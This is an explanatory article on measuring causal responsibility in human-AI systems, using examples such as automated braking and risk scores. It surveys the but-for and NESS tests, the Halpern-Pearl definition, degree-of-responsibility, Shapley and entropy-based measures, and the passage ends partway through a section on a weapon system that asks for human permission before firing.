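# Causal responsibility in human-AI systems and meaningful human control

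## What does causal responsibility mean when people and machines act together?

Causal responsibility is the extent to which an agent's act or omission brought about an outcome, leaving aside whether the agent is to blame. Philosophers and lawyers have long applied the idea to people. Over the past two decades, computer scientists and engineers have tried to measure it, and some now apply their measures to human-AI systems, in which the acts of one or more people and one or more automated systems jointly determine an outcome. Examples include a driver using a lane-keeping system and a judge consulting a computed risk score. When the outcome is bad, it is often unclear how much each party contributed and who should answer for it.

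In *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility*, George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2023) ask who is responsible when an automated car brakes abruptly to avoid a child who has walked onto the road, and the car behind runs into the automated car.

The word "responsible" covers three questions here. One is who caused the collision, and several parties did. The car would not have braked if the child had stayed on the pavement, and the hard stop would probably have done no harm if the driver behind had left a longer gap. Philosophers call statements about what would have happened if something had been different counterfactuals, and many accounts of causal responsibility build on them. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) requires only that an actor was a cause, even if it was not the sole or most important one. By that standard,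 the child, the automated car, the driver behind and the engineers who tuned the braking could all qualify.

The list of candidates for blame is shorter than the list of causes. Moral responsibility means being a fitting target of praise or blame, which requires powers that a mere cause may lack. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* points out that a young child can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility, and that an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect an explosion has still caused the explosion. The child is therefore not a candidate for blame, and neither is the automated car, on the usual view that present AI systems are not moral agents. That leaves the driver behind and the people who built and approved the car. Whether any of them deserves blame depends on facts that a causal account can leave out,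 such as whether the engineers had reason to expect that kind of stop to end in a collision.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm or be punished for it, and a party can be liable even if nobody blames it. If the driver behind was careless while delivering parcels for a firm, the firm may owe compensation even though its managers did nothing wrong. If a defective sensor made the automated car brake far harder than it needed to, the sensor's maker may have to pay no matter how careful it was.

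### Vincent's six senses

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar point with a story about a reckless captain who lost his ship. Hart used "responsibility" for the cause of the loss, the captain's duties, his incompetence and his liability. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, Nicole Vincent (2011) started from similar stories and separated six senses of the word.

| Sense | What it refers to | Example from the braking case |
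|---|---|---|
| Causal | The link between an act or event and an outcome | The car's sudden stop helped to bring about the collision |
| Role | The duties that come with a position | The driver behind has a duty to keep a safe distance |
| Capacity | The mental abilities an agent needs before others can expect things of it | The driver can judge a stopping distance, and the small child cannot |
| Outcome | A past event for which others may rightly hold someone to account | If the driver was following too closely, the collision counts against the driver |
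| Virtue | A character that takes duties seriously | The driver has been careful and considerate for thirty years |
| Liability | The burdens that someone must now bear | The driver must pay for the repair |

The senses depend on one another, which is one reason people confuse them. On Vincent's account, outcome responsibility comes from causal and role responsibility together. Any collision has many causes, and roles give us a reason to single one out. The driver's short gap stands out because drivers have a duty to leave room, whereas the family's decision to live on a busy street does not stand out, though it was also a cause. Judgments about liability draw on outcome responsibility and, to some extent, on character.

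An agent's capacity limits what others can expect of it. Vincent (2009), in *Responsibility*, illustrates this with two children. Jane is eight, makes her own lunch, does her homework and looks out for her brother. John is seventeen, skips school, keeps his bedroom filthy and leaves messes around the house for his family to clean up. Jane is responsible in the virtue sense but not yet in the capacity sense, while John is responsible only in the capacity sense. Because John is capable of more, he has more duties, and others can blame him for more. An automated car's spotless record would not show that the car has full capacity, just as Jane's good behaviour does not show that she has it.

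Other writers divide responsibility differently. Porter and colleagues follow Hart in distinguishing four senses (causal, role, liability and moral), and they split roles into tasks, moral duties and legal duties, so that an AI system can have tasks without having duties. Labels also vary, and what Vincent calls outcome responsibility is elsewhere called "retrospective", "historical" or simply "moral" responsibility. The number of senses matters little, as long as nobody treats a value for the sense in the first row of the table as a value for any of the others.

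### Why causing is not enough for blame

Most writers hold that causing an outcome is necessary but not sufficient for being blamed for it. It is necessary because something must connect the person to the outcome. A tailgater who hits nobody can still be blamed, but for tailgating rather than for a crash. Porter and colleagues write that without a causal link, actors are "not even in the ballpark" for liability or moral responsibility. In the encyclopedia entry *Causal Responsibility*, George reads Vincent as holding that outcome responsibility requires causal responsibility and that legal liability requires outcome responsibility.

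Causing an outcome is not sufficient for moral responsibility, because people cause things they could not have foreseen or avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, revised 2023) lists two further conditions that most analyses share, which are that the person could consider the likely consequences and was free to act otherwise. A driver who kept a generous gap and then slid on oil she could not see is a cause of the collision, but she has an excuse.

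The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. Porter and colleagues cite NHS England guidance that advises patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They reasonably consider this a mistake, since investigators need to discuss causes to find out how a patient came to harm. They find a related mistake in UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, under which responsibility and liability should "always" fall on people according to their role in a system's life cycle. But harm can occur even when someone has done everything their role demanded.

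The law departs from the pattern in two places. Under vicarious liability, one party, typically an employer, is liable for the wrongs of another, typically an employee. The delivery firm may have contributed little to the collision itself, but it is liable because of its relationship to the driver. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective car is liable only if the defect caused the harm, but the injured party need not show that the maker was careless. Strict offences in criminal law likewise do not require a guilty mind. Even a perfect measure of each party's causal share would therefore not determine how a court should divide the damages.

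### Looking back and looking ahead

All this concerns backward-looking responsibility, which is responsibility for what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is responsibility for seeing to what should happen. George and colleagues consider both for their braking car. They ask who is responsible for the crash, and how to design the car so that there is always some agent actively responsible for preventing a bad outcome.

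Forward-looking and backward-looking responsibility are connected, since a person who neglects a duty may have to answer for the result. If an engineer was supposed to test emergency stops with traffic close behind and skipped the test, she is partly answerable for the collision. Legal theorists tend to focus on backward-looking responsibility. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, a psychological study of how people assign responsibility, reports the legal theorist Peter Cane's reply that forward-looking responsibility matters equally, because the law assigns responsibility to prevent bad conduct as well as to punish it. Vincent classes liability as forward-looking, presumably because the burden is still to come, while Porter and colleagues class it as backward-looking because the harm has already occurred.

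*Responsibility of AI Systems* (Dastani and Yazdanpanah, 2022) distinguishes actual causality, as in "John caused the accident", from type causality, as in "smoking causes cancer". These roughly match a court's question of whether a particular stop caused a particular collision and a designer's question of which ways of braking tend to cause collisions over millions of trips. Answering one question can help answer the other, but a measure built for single events is not enough to show a designer what to change.

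Forward-looking duties are also hard to assign when the technology is new. Van de Poel and Sand (2018), in *Varieties of responsibility*, discuss the suggestion that innovators have responsibilities to society beyond the ordinary ones. They treat allocating these responsibilities as a philosophical problem in its own right, because innovation involves many agents and its effects are hard to predict.

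### What a learning system changes

Ordinary machines can cause harm, but we don't hold them accountable for it, and so far the law treats AI the same way. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) compares AI systems in tort law, the law of civil wrongs, to dogs, which can injure people but remain legal objects. We therefore have to look for whoever is responsible among the people around the machine, and that person is harder to identify when the machine learns.

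Part of the problem is that learning systems are opaque. They derive their behaviour from data, so even their builders may struggle to explain why a car braked as hard as it did, and users usually know less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes American judges who consulted risk scores in sentencing and parole decisions. A 2016 investigation found that the judges did not fully understand how the tool calculated its probabilities, partly because the algorithm was proprietary. A judge in that position helps to cause the sentence but may not be able to evaluate the score she relies on.

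Shared control brings a different problem, older than machine learning: people who could object may trust the machine too much to do so. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, equipped with the Aegis automated defence system, mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking aircraft and shot it down, killing all 290 passengers. Two warships nearby had identified the aircraft correctly, but their captains did not challenge the *Vincennes* because they assumed that Aegis gave its crew better information. Drivers of autonomous vehicles may not even have time to object. Porter and colleagues call it unfeasible to expect a person to take over such a vehicle safely in under ten seconds. A driver who fails to do so is still the nearest human cause, and so the easiest person to blame for a fault that others built in.

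Many other people may contribute to an outcome, a situation usually called the problem of many hands. The standard example in computing is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of earlier reports, and concluded that it was hard to blame a single person. The Therac-25 ran conventional software, whereas a learning system also involves the people who collect the data, train the model and adapt it for a product.

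Recent writers disagree about how far responsibility for what an AI system does can be traced back to particular people. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) argues that in current systems the chain of intentional human acts is unbroken at every layer, so courts can follow the design decisions and apportion liability along them. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more doubtful, arguing that what an AI agent is in effect designed to do changes from one user request to the next, and that there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human. But even an unbroken chain would show only that many people were causes. To apportion liability, courts would also need some view of how much each person contributed.

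A responsibility gap is a harm caused through an automated system for which no person can fairly be held responsible. It occurs when the system itself cannot be held responsible and the people involved lacked the control or knowledge that blame requires. Philosophers dispute how common such gaps are, and some deny that they exist, though *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points to the difficult case of an AI agent with no identifiable owner.

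Many who worry about responsibility gaps want people to keep meaningful human control. This means that a system responds to relevant human reasons and that someone can trace its behaviour to a person who can answer for it. In the braking case, the car would have to respond to the danger behind it as well as to the child in front, and an identifiable person would have to be able to answer for how it weighs the two.

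### The claim that existing measures fall short

Tracing of that kind requires knowing who contributed what, and George and colleagues argue that existing measures cannot establish this for traffic. One engineering approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, is a set of rules for automated driving that turns the duty of care in tort law into "proper responses". Whoever deviates from them is responsible if something goes wrong. But human drivers on the same road may not know the proper response or be able to carry it out. Other engineers add a responsibility term to the cost function, the score that a car's planning software minimises when it chooses a path. George and colleagues object that such methods do not ground "responsibility" in its meaning in ethics and philosophy.

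Feasible Action-Space Reduction (FeAR) measures causal responsibility by how far one agent's move narrows the safe moves open to another. Its developers say that measures from philosophy and theoretical computer science are better grounded than some others, but suit abstract cases in which an agent can choose not to act. Drivers don't have that choice, because a stationary car still gets in someone's way. FeAR was first defined on a grid, and *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) has since extended it to continuous movement.

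George and colleagues conclude from this that safety and meaningful human control in automated driving require a common interdisciplinary framework that road users, manufacturers, traffic designers, regulators and policy makers can all use, and they offer FeAR as a step towards one. Their evidence is a review of earlier measures and a handful of simulated cases, and it bears much more on their criticism of those measures than on the proposed framework. Even if the criticism is right, engineers and courts might each need a better measure of their own rather than a shared framework. They also concede that FeAR can't be compared straightforwardly with other models of causal responsibility, because it concerns the state and safety of an agent at one instant and the others concern events. Anyone who wants a shared framework will have to find a way to make that comparison or explain why the framework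 doesn't need it.

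## When is an action a cause of an outcome, and to what degree?

Dividing responsibility between a person and a machine requires knowing which acts caused the outcome. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which an act caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern (2014) traces the test to David Hume and calls it perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases. It works well in simple cases, such as the child's step in front of the braking car.

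The but-for test fails when several acts would each have been enough to cause an outcome, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. If one of them had not fired, he would still have died from the other's shot. By the but-for test neither shooter caused the death, which can't be right, since nothing else killed him. People and machines can easily overdetermine an outcome together. If a bank lends only when a loan officer and a scoring system both approve, and both reject an applicant, neither rejection passes the but-for test.

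The but-for test also fails in cases of what philosophers call preemption, where one act causes an outcome that another act would otherwise have caused. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. But the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the test.

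### Writing the case down as a model

Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation in 2001 that was meant to handle both problems, and they revised it in 2005. It relies on structural causal models, which are sets of variables with equations for how each variable depends on the others. Exogenous variables get their values from outside the model. Endogenous variables get theirs from the equations. A complete model of the two shooters looks like this:

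- Exogenous variables: U₁ and U₂, which stand for whatever leads each person to shoot or not (1 or 0).
- Endogenous variables: A (the first person shoots), B (the second person shoots) and D (the man dies), each 1 for yes and 0 for no.
- Equations: A = U₁, B = U₂, D = max(A, B).

In the actual case U₁ and U₂ are both 1, so A, B and D are all 1.

To compute a counterfactual, we replace the equations for one or more variables with fixed values and solve the rest. Stopping the first shooter means replacing A = U₁ with A = 0. B is still 1, so D = max(0, 1) = 1 and the man dies. If we set both A and B to 0, he lives. The equations run in one direction only, so if a surgeon saves the man, we set D to 0 and leave A and B at 1, because saving him does not undo the shots. If it took both bullets to kill him, only the equation for D would change, to D = min(A, B), and each shot would pass the but-for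 test.

### Halpern's three conditions

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version of the definition. Let X be one or more variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and the outcome both really happened.
- AC2: There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if we hold those variables at their actual values and change X, the outcome does not happen.
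- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test, except that some facts of the actual situation may be held fixed. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, "shooting and sneezing" would be a cause of the death whenever shooting was.

The first shot alone meets AC1, since she fired and he died. It fails AC2, because the man still dies if we set A to 0, whether we freeze B at 1 or leave it alone. The second shot fails for the same reason. The two shots together meet AC2, because the man lives if we set both A and B to 0. They also meet AC3, because neither shot meets AC2 alone. The cause of death is therefore the two shots jointly, and each shot is what Halpern calls part of a cause. He remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition, so the result is less odd than it sounds. Under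 the 2001 and 2005 versions, each shot is a cause by itself, because those versions let us test the first shot in an imaginary situation where the second person doesn't fire.

For the bottle we need two more variables, one for whether Suzy's rock hits and one for whether Billy's does. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's hits if he throws and Suzy's doesn't hit. Billy's rock did not hit, so we freeze that variable at 0. With it frozen, the bottle would not break if Suzy didn't throw, so her throw is a cause. No choice of frozen variables makes Billy's throw a cause. But a model with variables only for the throws and the bottle has the same equations as the two shooters, so it cannot distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern compares this to evidence in court. To argue that one gunman's bullet killed the victim rather than another's, a lawyer needs some fact that would have been different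 if the other bullet had killed the victim, such as the side on which the bullet entered.

### The NESS test and shares of causation

Legal philosophers developed another way to handle overdetermination, the NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), which H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré first stated and Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. *Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) counts an act as a cause if it belongs to a set of events that all occurred and together suffice for the outcome, and the set would not suffice without it. The first shot passes because it suffices by itself, and removing it leaves an empty set. The test also works when no act suffices alone. Suppose three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, and any two could have done it. No single walker's effort was necessary or sufficient, but each counts as a cause because each walker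 belongs to two pairs that could have lifted the trunk and needed both members.

Preemption is harder for the NESS test. Billy's throw was accurate and hard enough to break the bottle, so on a loose reading of "sufficient" he would count as a cause. To avoid this, defenders have to define "sufficient" in a way that takes into account that his rock never reached an intact bottle. Formal versions do this, and they bring the test closer to its rival. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, shows that a definition he had proposed with Joost Vennekens amounts to the NESS test plus a requirement that the cause made a counterfactual difference. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a version of the NESS test agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition. All the examples he and Pearl had considered meet those conditions.

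The NESS test also offers a way to measure degrees. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, list several philosophers who hold that causal contribution is something there can be more or less of. Braham and van Hees, who are on the list, accept that being a cause is all or nothing, like being pregnant. What varies, they argue, is how many sufficient sets need a given act. They call an act critical to a sufficient set if the set stops being sufficient without it. An agent's share is then:

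βᵢ = (number of sets to which i's act is critical) ÷ (the sum of those numbers for all agents)

The shooters get 1/2 each. Each shot is critical to the set containing only that shot, and neither is critical to the set containing both.

The shares can be unequal. In one of Braham and van Hees's examples, a committee of five adopts a proposal if member 1 votes for it or if at least three of the other four do, and all five vote in favour. Member 1's vote is critical when at most two others are in the set, which happens in 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 sets. Each other member is critical in three. Member 1's share is therefore 11/23, and the others get 3/23 each. The more usual, strict form of the NESS test counts only sets in which every member is critical. That would give member 1 a share of 1/13 and the others 3/13 each, so the one person who could pass the proposal alone would get the smallest share, a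 result Braham and van Hees reasonably reject.

Braham and van Hees's measure can disagree with Halpern's definition. Suppose one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant in a river, another dumps 60, and 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, only the larger polluter is a cause, because its waste was enough by itself and the smaller company's was not. Braham and van Hees would split the waste into 20-kilogram units and count each as a separate act. The larger polluter then has five units and the smaller has three, so the smaller polluter's share is 3/8. Halpern concedes that the right answer isn't clear and that the law would typically count the smaller company as a contributor.

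Braham and van Hees warn against reading their measure of causal contribution as a measure of responsibility. Suppose a junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, who could have overruled him, stays silent. The measure gives the two officers equal shares, but Braham and van Hees consider the senior officer clearly more responsible.

### How far an act was from being decisive

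Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure something else, which is how much would have to change before the act became decisive. An act that was not a cause has a degree of responsibility of 0. Otherwise its degree is:

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the act alone.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote could change the result. For one vote to become decisive, five of the other voters would have to switch sides, making the result 6 to 5. So k = 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is already 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so k = 0 and each of those voters has a degree of 1. The five on the losing side have a degree of 0. The two shooters have 1/2 each if either bullet would have killed the man, and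 1 each if it took both. When either the loan officer or the scoring system can turn an applicant down, each has a degree of 1/2 for the refusal. Each would have 1 if the bank refused only applicants that both had rejected.

Chockler and Halpern point out that the measure is also useful when designing a system, since engineers who want fault tolerance should make sure no component has a high degree of responsibility for an outcome they need. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that experiments have found that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

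The measure doesn't divide responsibility among the causes. The degrees of the six winning voters add up to 6, so a court could not use them directly to split a bill. The measure also ignores how many others were equally decisive. Chockler and Halpern note that a lone voter who wins an election 1 to 0 gets a degree of 1, as does each winning voter in a 100 to 99 result. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

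A more awkward problem comes from the 2001 definition of causation they built on. Suppose Ames beats Bell by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, Cole, gets no votes. Halpern credits Jonathan Livengood with noticing that Bell's two voters then count as causes of Ames's victory. If eight of Ames's supporters had switched to Cole, a Bell voter who also switched to Cole would have produced a tie between Ames and Cole. So k = 8, and each Bell voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/9 for Ames's victory, while each Ames voter has 1/8. Under the 2015 definition, Bell's voters are not causes at all. The 11 to 0 result stays the same under that definition, because the smallest joint cause of the victory is then six votes, which again suggests 1/6 each.

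All these calculations assume that we know the facts and how the world works. The people involved often did not, so Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame. List the situations an agent considers possible before acting, with a probability for each, and work out the agent's degree of responsibility in each one. Then:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

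Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the other nine have 0. But if each thought there was a one in ten chance that his rifle held the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

The degree of blame depends on whose beliefs we use, and from when. If a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, her degree of blame is 0 given her own beliefs, but high given the beliefs she would have had if she had read the literature and checked the patient. We face the same choice when we assess someone who follows an automated recommendation without knowing how often such recommendations are wrong.

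Calculating blame from beliefs held after the event can give yet another figure. In an example from Glenn Shafer, a farmer's insecticide raises his neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone falls ill, the spraying costs the neighbour $30 on average. Once he has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would not have caught it without the spraying, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3, or $100 of the $300. "Blame" is a technical term here, and moral blame requires more, including attention to what else the agent could have done and how burdensome it would have been.

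### Dividing an outcome with the Shapley value

If the aim is to share out a total, the best-known tool is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the contributors join one at a time. Credit each with whatever their arrival adds, and average over every possible order of arrival. If v(S) is what a group S achieves by itself and n is the number of contributors, contributor i gets:

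φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every group S that does not include i.

Two contributors can be added in two orders. Suppose a radiologist alone would find 60 of the tumours in a batch of scans, a detection system alone would find 70, and together they find 90. The radiologist adds 60 if she comes first and 90 − 70 = 20 if she comes second, so her average is 40. The system adds 70 if it comes first and 90 − 60 = 30 if it comes second, so its average is 50. The two averages add up to the 90 tumours found together.

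For a single event, we can let v be 1 when a group's acts suffice for the outcome and 0 when they don't. Suppose there are two shooters. The first in an ordering gets all the credit if either bullet is enough, and the second gets it all if it takes both. Averaged over the two orderings, each shooter gets 1/2 either way, so the Shapley value is the same in both cases, whereas 1/(k + 1) differs.

| Case | Passes the but-for test | 1/(k + 1) | β | Shapley value |
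|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shooters, either bullet is enough | Neither | 1/2 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Two shooters, it takes both bullets | Both | 1 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Vote of 11 to 0 | Nobody | 1/6 each | 1/11 each | 1/11 each |
| Vote of 6 to 5 | The six winning voters | 1 each | 1/6 each | 1/6 each |
| Committee of five, all in favour | Nobody | 1/3 each | 11/23 for member 1, 3/23 for each other | 3/5 for member 1, 1/10 for each other |

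In the committee case, 1/(k + 1) gives all five members the same degree of responsibility, because two other votes would have to change before anyone's vote became decisive. Yet only member 1 could have passed the proposal alone. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) makes a similar criticism. In its example, player 3 could bring about an outcome with either player 1 or player 2. All three get a degree of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both pairs. The Shapley value is 2/3 for player 3 and 1/6 for each of the others. The paper also notes that the degree of responsibility is designed for comparisons across different models, whereas its own Shapley-based measure compares the players within one model.

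Braham and van Hees object to using the Shapley value to measure causation. Shapley derived the value from a few axioms. One of them, additivity, requires a contributor's value in two combined games to equal the sum of its values in each. Braham and van Hees argue that combining two situations can produce an entirely different set of causal relations, so there is no reason to expect the values to add up. Someone could still average over orders of arrival without accepting the axiom, but would need another reason to do so when, as with the shooters, nobody arrived first.

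### What the modeller chooses to include

All of these results depend on how we describe the case. Halpern shows that adding one variable can change what counts as a cause. His example is a forest fire that lightning and a dropped match would each have started, but the same point applies to the shooters. Suppose we add a variable C for "the second bullet kills him without the first", which is 1 if B = 1 and A = 0, and replace the last equation with D = max(A, C). The man lives or dies in the same circumstances as before. But C is actually 0, and if we hold it there and take away the first shot, he lives. The first shot is now a cause by itself, and the second is not part of one.

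These are in effect the equations for Suzy and Billy. Suzy's rock reached the bottle first, which justified treating the throws differently, but the two bullets arrived together, and nothing about the shooting justifies favouring either shooter. Halpern regards this sensitivity as a feature, since including a variable like C shows that we care specifically about whether the first bullet was responsible. He had already argued in his 2014 review that there is not necessarily a right model, and that the definition rightly shifts the dispute to whose model represents the world better. An explicit model makes such disagreements easier to see, but it is less help to a court that has to choose between a carmaker's model and an injured driver's. Because the result depends on the model, a figure such as 1/2 has little meaning unless the model comes with it.

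A contributor's share also depends on how we count contributions. Braham and van Hees imagine three firms that each dump enough toxin to kill a river's fish, so each has a share of 1/3. Then one firm buys another and continues dumping for both. The two remaining firms have 1/2 each if we count firms, but the larger one has 2/3 if we count acts of dumping. Braham and van Hees prefer to count acts, since nothing about the pollution has changed except who does it. The same issue arises for an automated car, whose share could depend on whether the modeller treats the software as one contributor or as several modules.

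### What counts as normal

Even with well-chosen variables, a definition can conflict with people's judgments about what caused an outcome. Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the man survives. Either the assassin's decision or the antidote would have been enough for him to survive. The equations are the same as for the two shooters, so any definition that relies on equations alone must treat the antidote like one of the shots. Under the earlier definitions the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, and under the 2015 definition it is part of a cause, but few people would say it saved him, because there was no poison.

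*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) deals with this by adding a ranking of situations by how normal they are, though some pairs can't be ranked against each other. When we test for a cause, we may consider only situations at least as normal as the actual one. To show that the antidote mattered, we would have to imagine that the assassin used the poison and the bodyguard did nothing. Poisoning is less normal than restraint, but leaving out the antidote is more normal than adding it, so this situation can't be ranked against the actual one and we can't use it. The shooters remain causes because a situation in which nobody fires is more normal than one in which both do.

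The ranking also helps identify which omissions are causes. If a hospital has 100 doctors and none of them treats a patient, the but-for test counts all 100 failures as causes of his continued illness. Halpern notes that doctors do not normally treat patients assigned to someone else. If the ranking reflects this, only the assigned doctor's failure counts as a cause.

Halpern himself raises the objection that this gives the modeller too much freedom. Anyone who wants to deny that an act was a cause can rank the actual situation as more normal than every situation needed for the test. He replies that normality is not arbitrary. Psychologists have found that it depends on how often things happen, on moral rules and on conventions, and the law also supplies standards. For example, a seat belt that breaks in a crash can count as a cause of death if it was weaker than the legal standard; otherwise,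 the death is blamed on the force of the crash. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015) agrees that norms affect causal judgments but finds this representation of normality inadequate and introduces norms as a separate element.

Halpern's reply limits the modeller's freedom, but it also changes what the definition measures. Halpern and Hitchcock cite a study by Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong in which people were more likely to call an act a cause if they thought it morally wrong. A definition that follows those judgments may match ordinary speech better, but it no longer separates causation from blame. Anyone who then uses it to help assign blame risks counting the same wrong twice.

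For new machines, standards of normality can also conflict. A very abrupt stop may be rare among human drivers, but routine for a particular automated car and required by that car's safety standard. Whether the stop counts as a cause of a rear-end collision could depend on which standard of normality the modeller uses.

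## How much does a human contribute when a machine advises or decides?

The measures so far mostly suit a single event whose facts are known. A bank that wants to know how much its loan officers add to a scoring system must consider thousands of decisions, with officers and a system that are both usually but not always right. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, argue that a measure of the form 1/(k + 1) is of limited use here because it ignores probabilities and assesses only one known set of acts after the fact. A designer needs an average over future cases, which ResQu calculates using information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty.

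### Entropy and the human share

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about something before we find it out. If X can take several values x, each with probability p(x), its entropy is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, because a guess of heads is usually right. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

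Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y. To compute it, we find the entropy of X for each value of Y and average the results, weighting each by how often that value of Y occurs. If X is whether a lamp is lit and Y is the position of its switch, H(X | Y) is 0, because the switch's position determines whether the lamp is lit. If Y is the position of a switch in another house, knowing it doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the lamp, so H(X | Y) equals H(X).

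Douer and Meyer define the human's share of causal responsibility as the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's part is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action finally carried out. Y₁ to Yₘ are the readings the machine takes, Yₐ is its analysis of them, and Yₛ is the action it selects. The human's share is 0 if the machine's variables completely determine Z, and 1 if Z is statistically independent of them.

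In the simplest case the machine gives a verdict, Y, and a person then chooses an action, X, which decides the outcome. The formula becomes:

Resp(X) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the two taken together.

The model assumes that the system is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistical pattern doesn't change and that a long enough record would reveal it. This excludes operators who are still learning or getting tired. When Douer and Meyer predict the human's share in advance, they also assume that the person is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is.

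### An alarm that is on half the time

An invented example, not from Douer and Meyer, illustrates the formula. An alarm is on in half of all cases, and an operator decides each time whether to shut down a pump. If she shuts it down whenever the alarm is on and never otherwise, the alarm fully determines her decisions, so H(X | Y) and her share are both 0.

Now suppose she departs from the alarm at random in 10% of cases, whether it is on or off. She still shuts the pump down half the time, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know what the alarm showed, her action is like the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, so H(X | Y) is 0.47 bits. Her share is therefore 0.47. Other rates of departure give other shares:

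| How often she departs from the alarm | Her share |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 0.1% of cases | 0.01 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 10% of cases | 0.47 |
| 50% of cases | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

An operator who tosses a coin gets full responsibility, and one who always does the opposite of what the alarm indicates gets none.

The 10% row poses the biggest problem for the measure. The operator departs from the alarm at random, perhaps because she is distracted. A colleague might depart from it just as often, but only when she notices that it is wrong. If the alarm's errors are split evenly between false alarms and missed faults, both have a share of 0.47. The formula depends only on how often actions and alarms go together, so it counts random departures as contribution.

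The measure can be defended on the grounds that a careless operator does change what happens to the pump, and a measure of causation need not reward good judgment. When Douer and Meyer predict a share for a perfectly rational operator, they also exclude careless departures by assumption. But investigators can apply the same formula to the recorded behaviour of real people, who may not be rational, and a high score may then reflect carelessness.

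The formula can also miss causation altogether. Suppose the operator never looks at the alarm and judges by the sound of the pump, and both she and the alarm are always right. Her actions match the alarm perfectly, so her share is 0. In a structural causal model of the case, however, disconnecting the alarm would change nothing, and she would be making every decision. Douer and Meyer call this share the human's "unique" contribution, which is more accurate than calling it responsibility.

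The formula also leaves out the stakes. An operator who overrides the alarm once in a thousand cases has a share of 0.01, even if following the alarm in that case would have killed someone.

### The weapon that asks permission

Douer and Meyer first applied ResQu to a weapon system that finds and classifies objects by itself but needs some human involvement before it fires. They describe both the person and the machine using signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise. A detector's sensitivity, written d′, is its ability to tell targets from everything else. A detector with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart, and one with a d′ of 3 can tell them apart well. Its response criterion, β, is how strong the evidence must be before it classifies something as a target. The best criterion depends on how common targets are and how serious each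 kind of mistake is.

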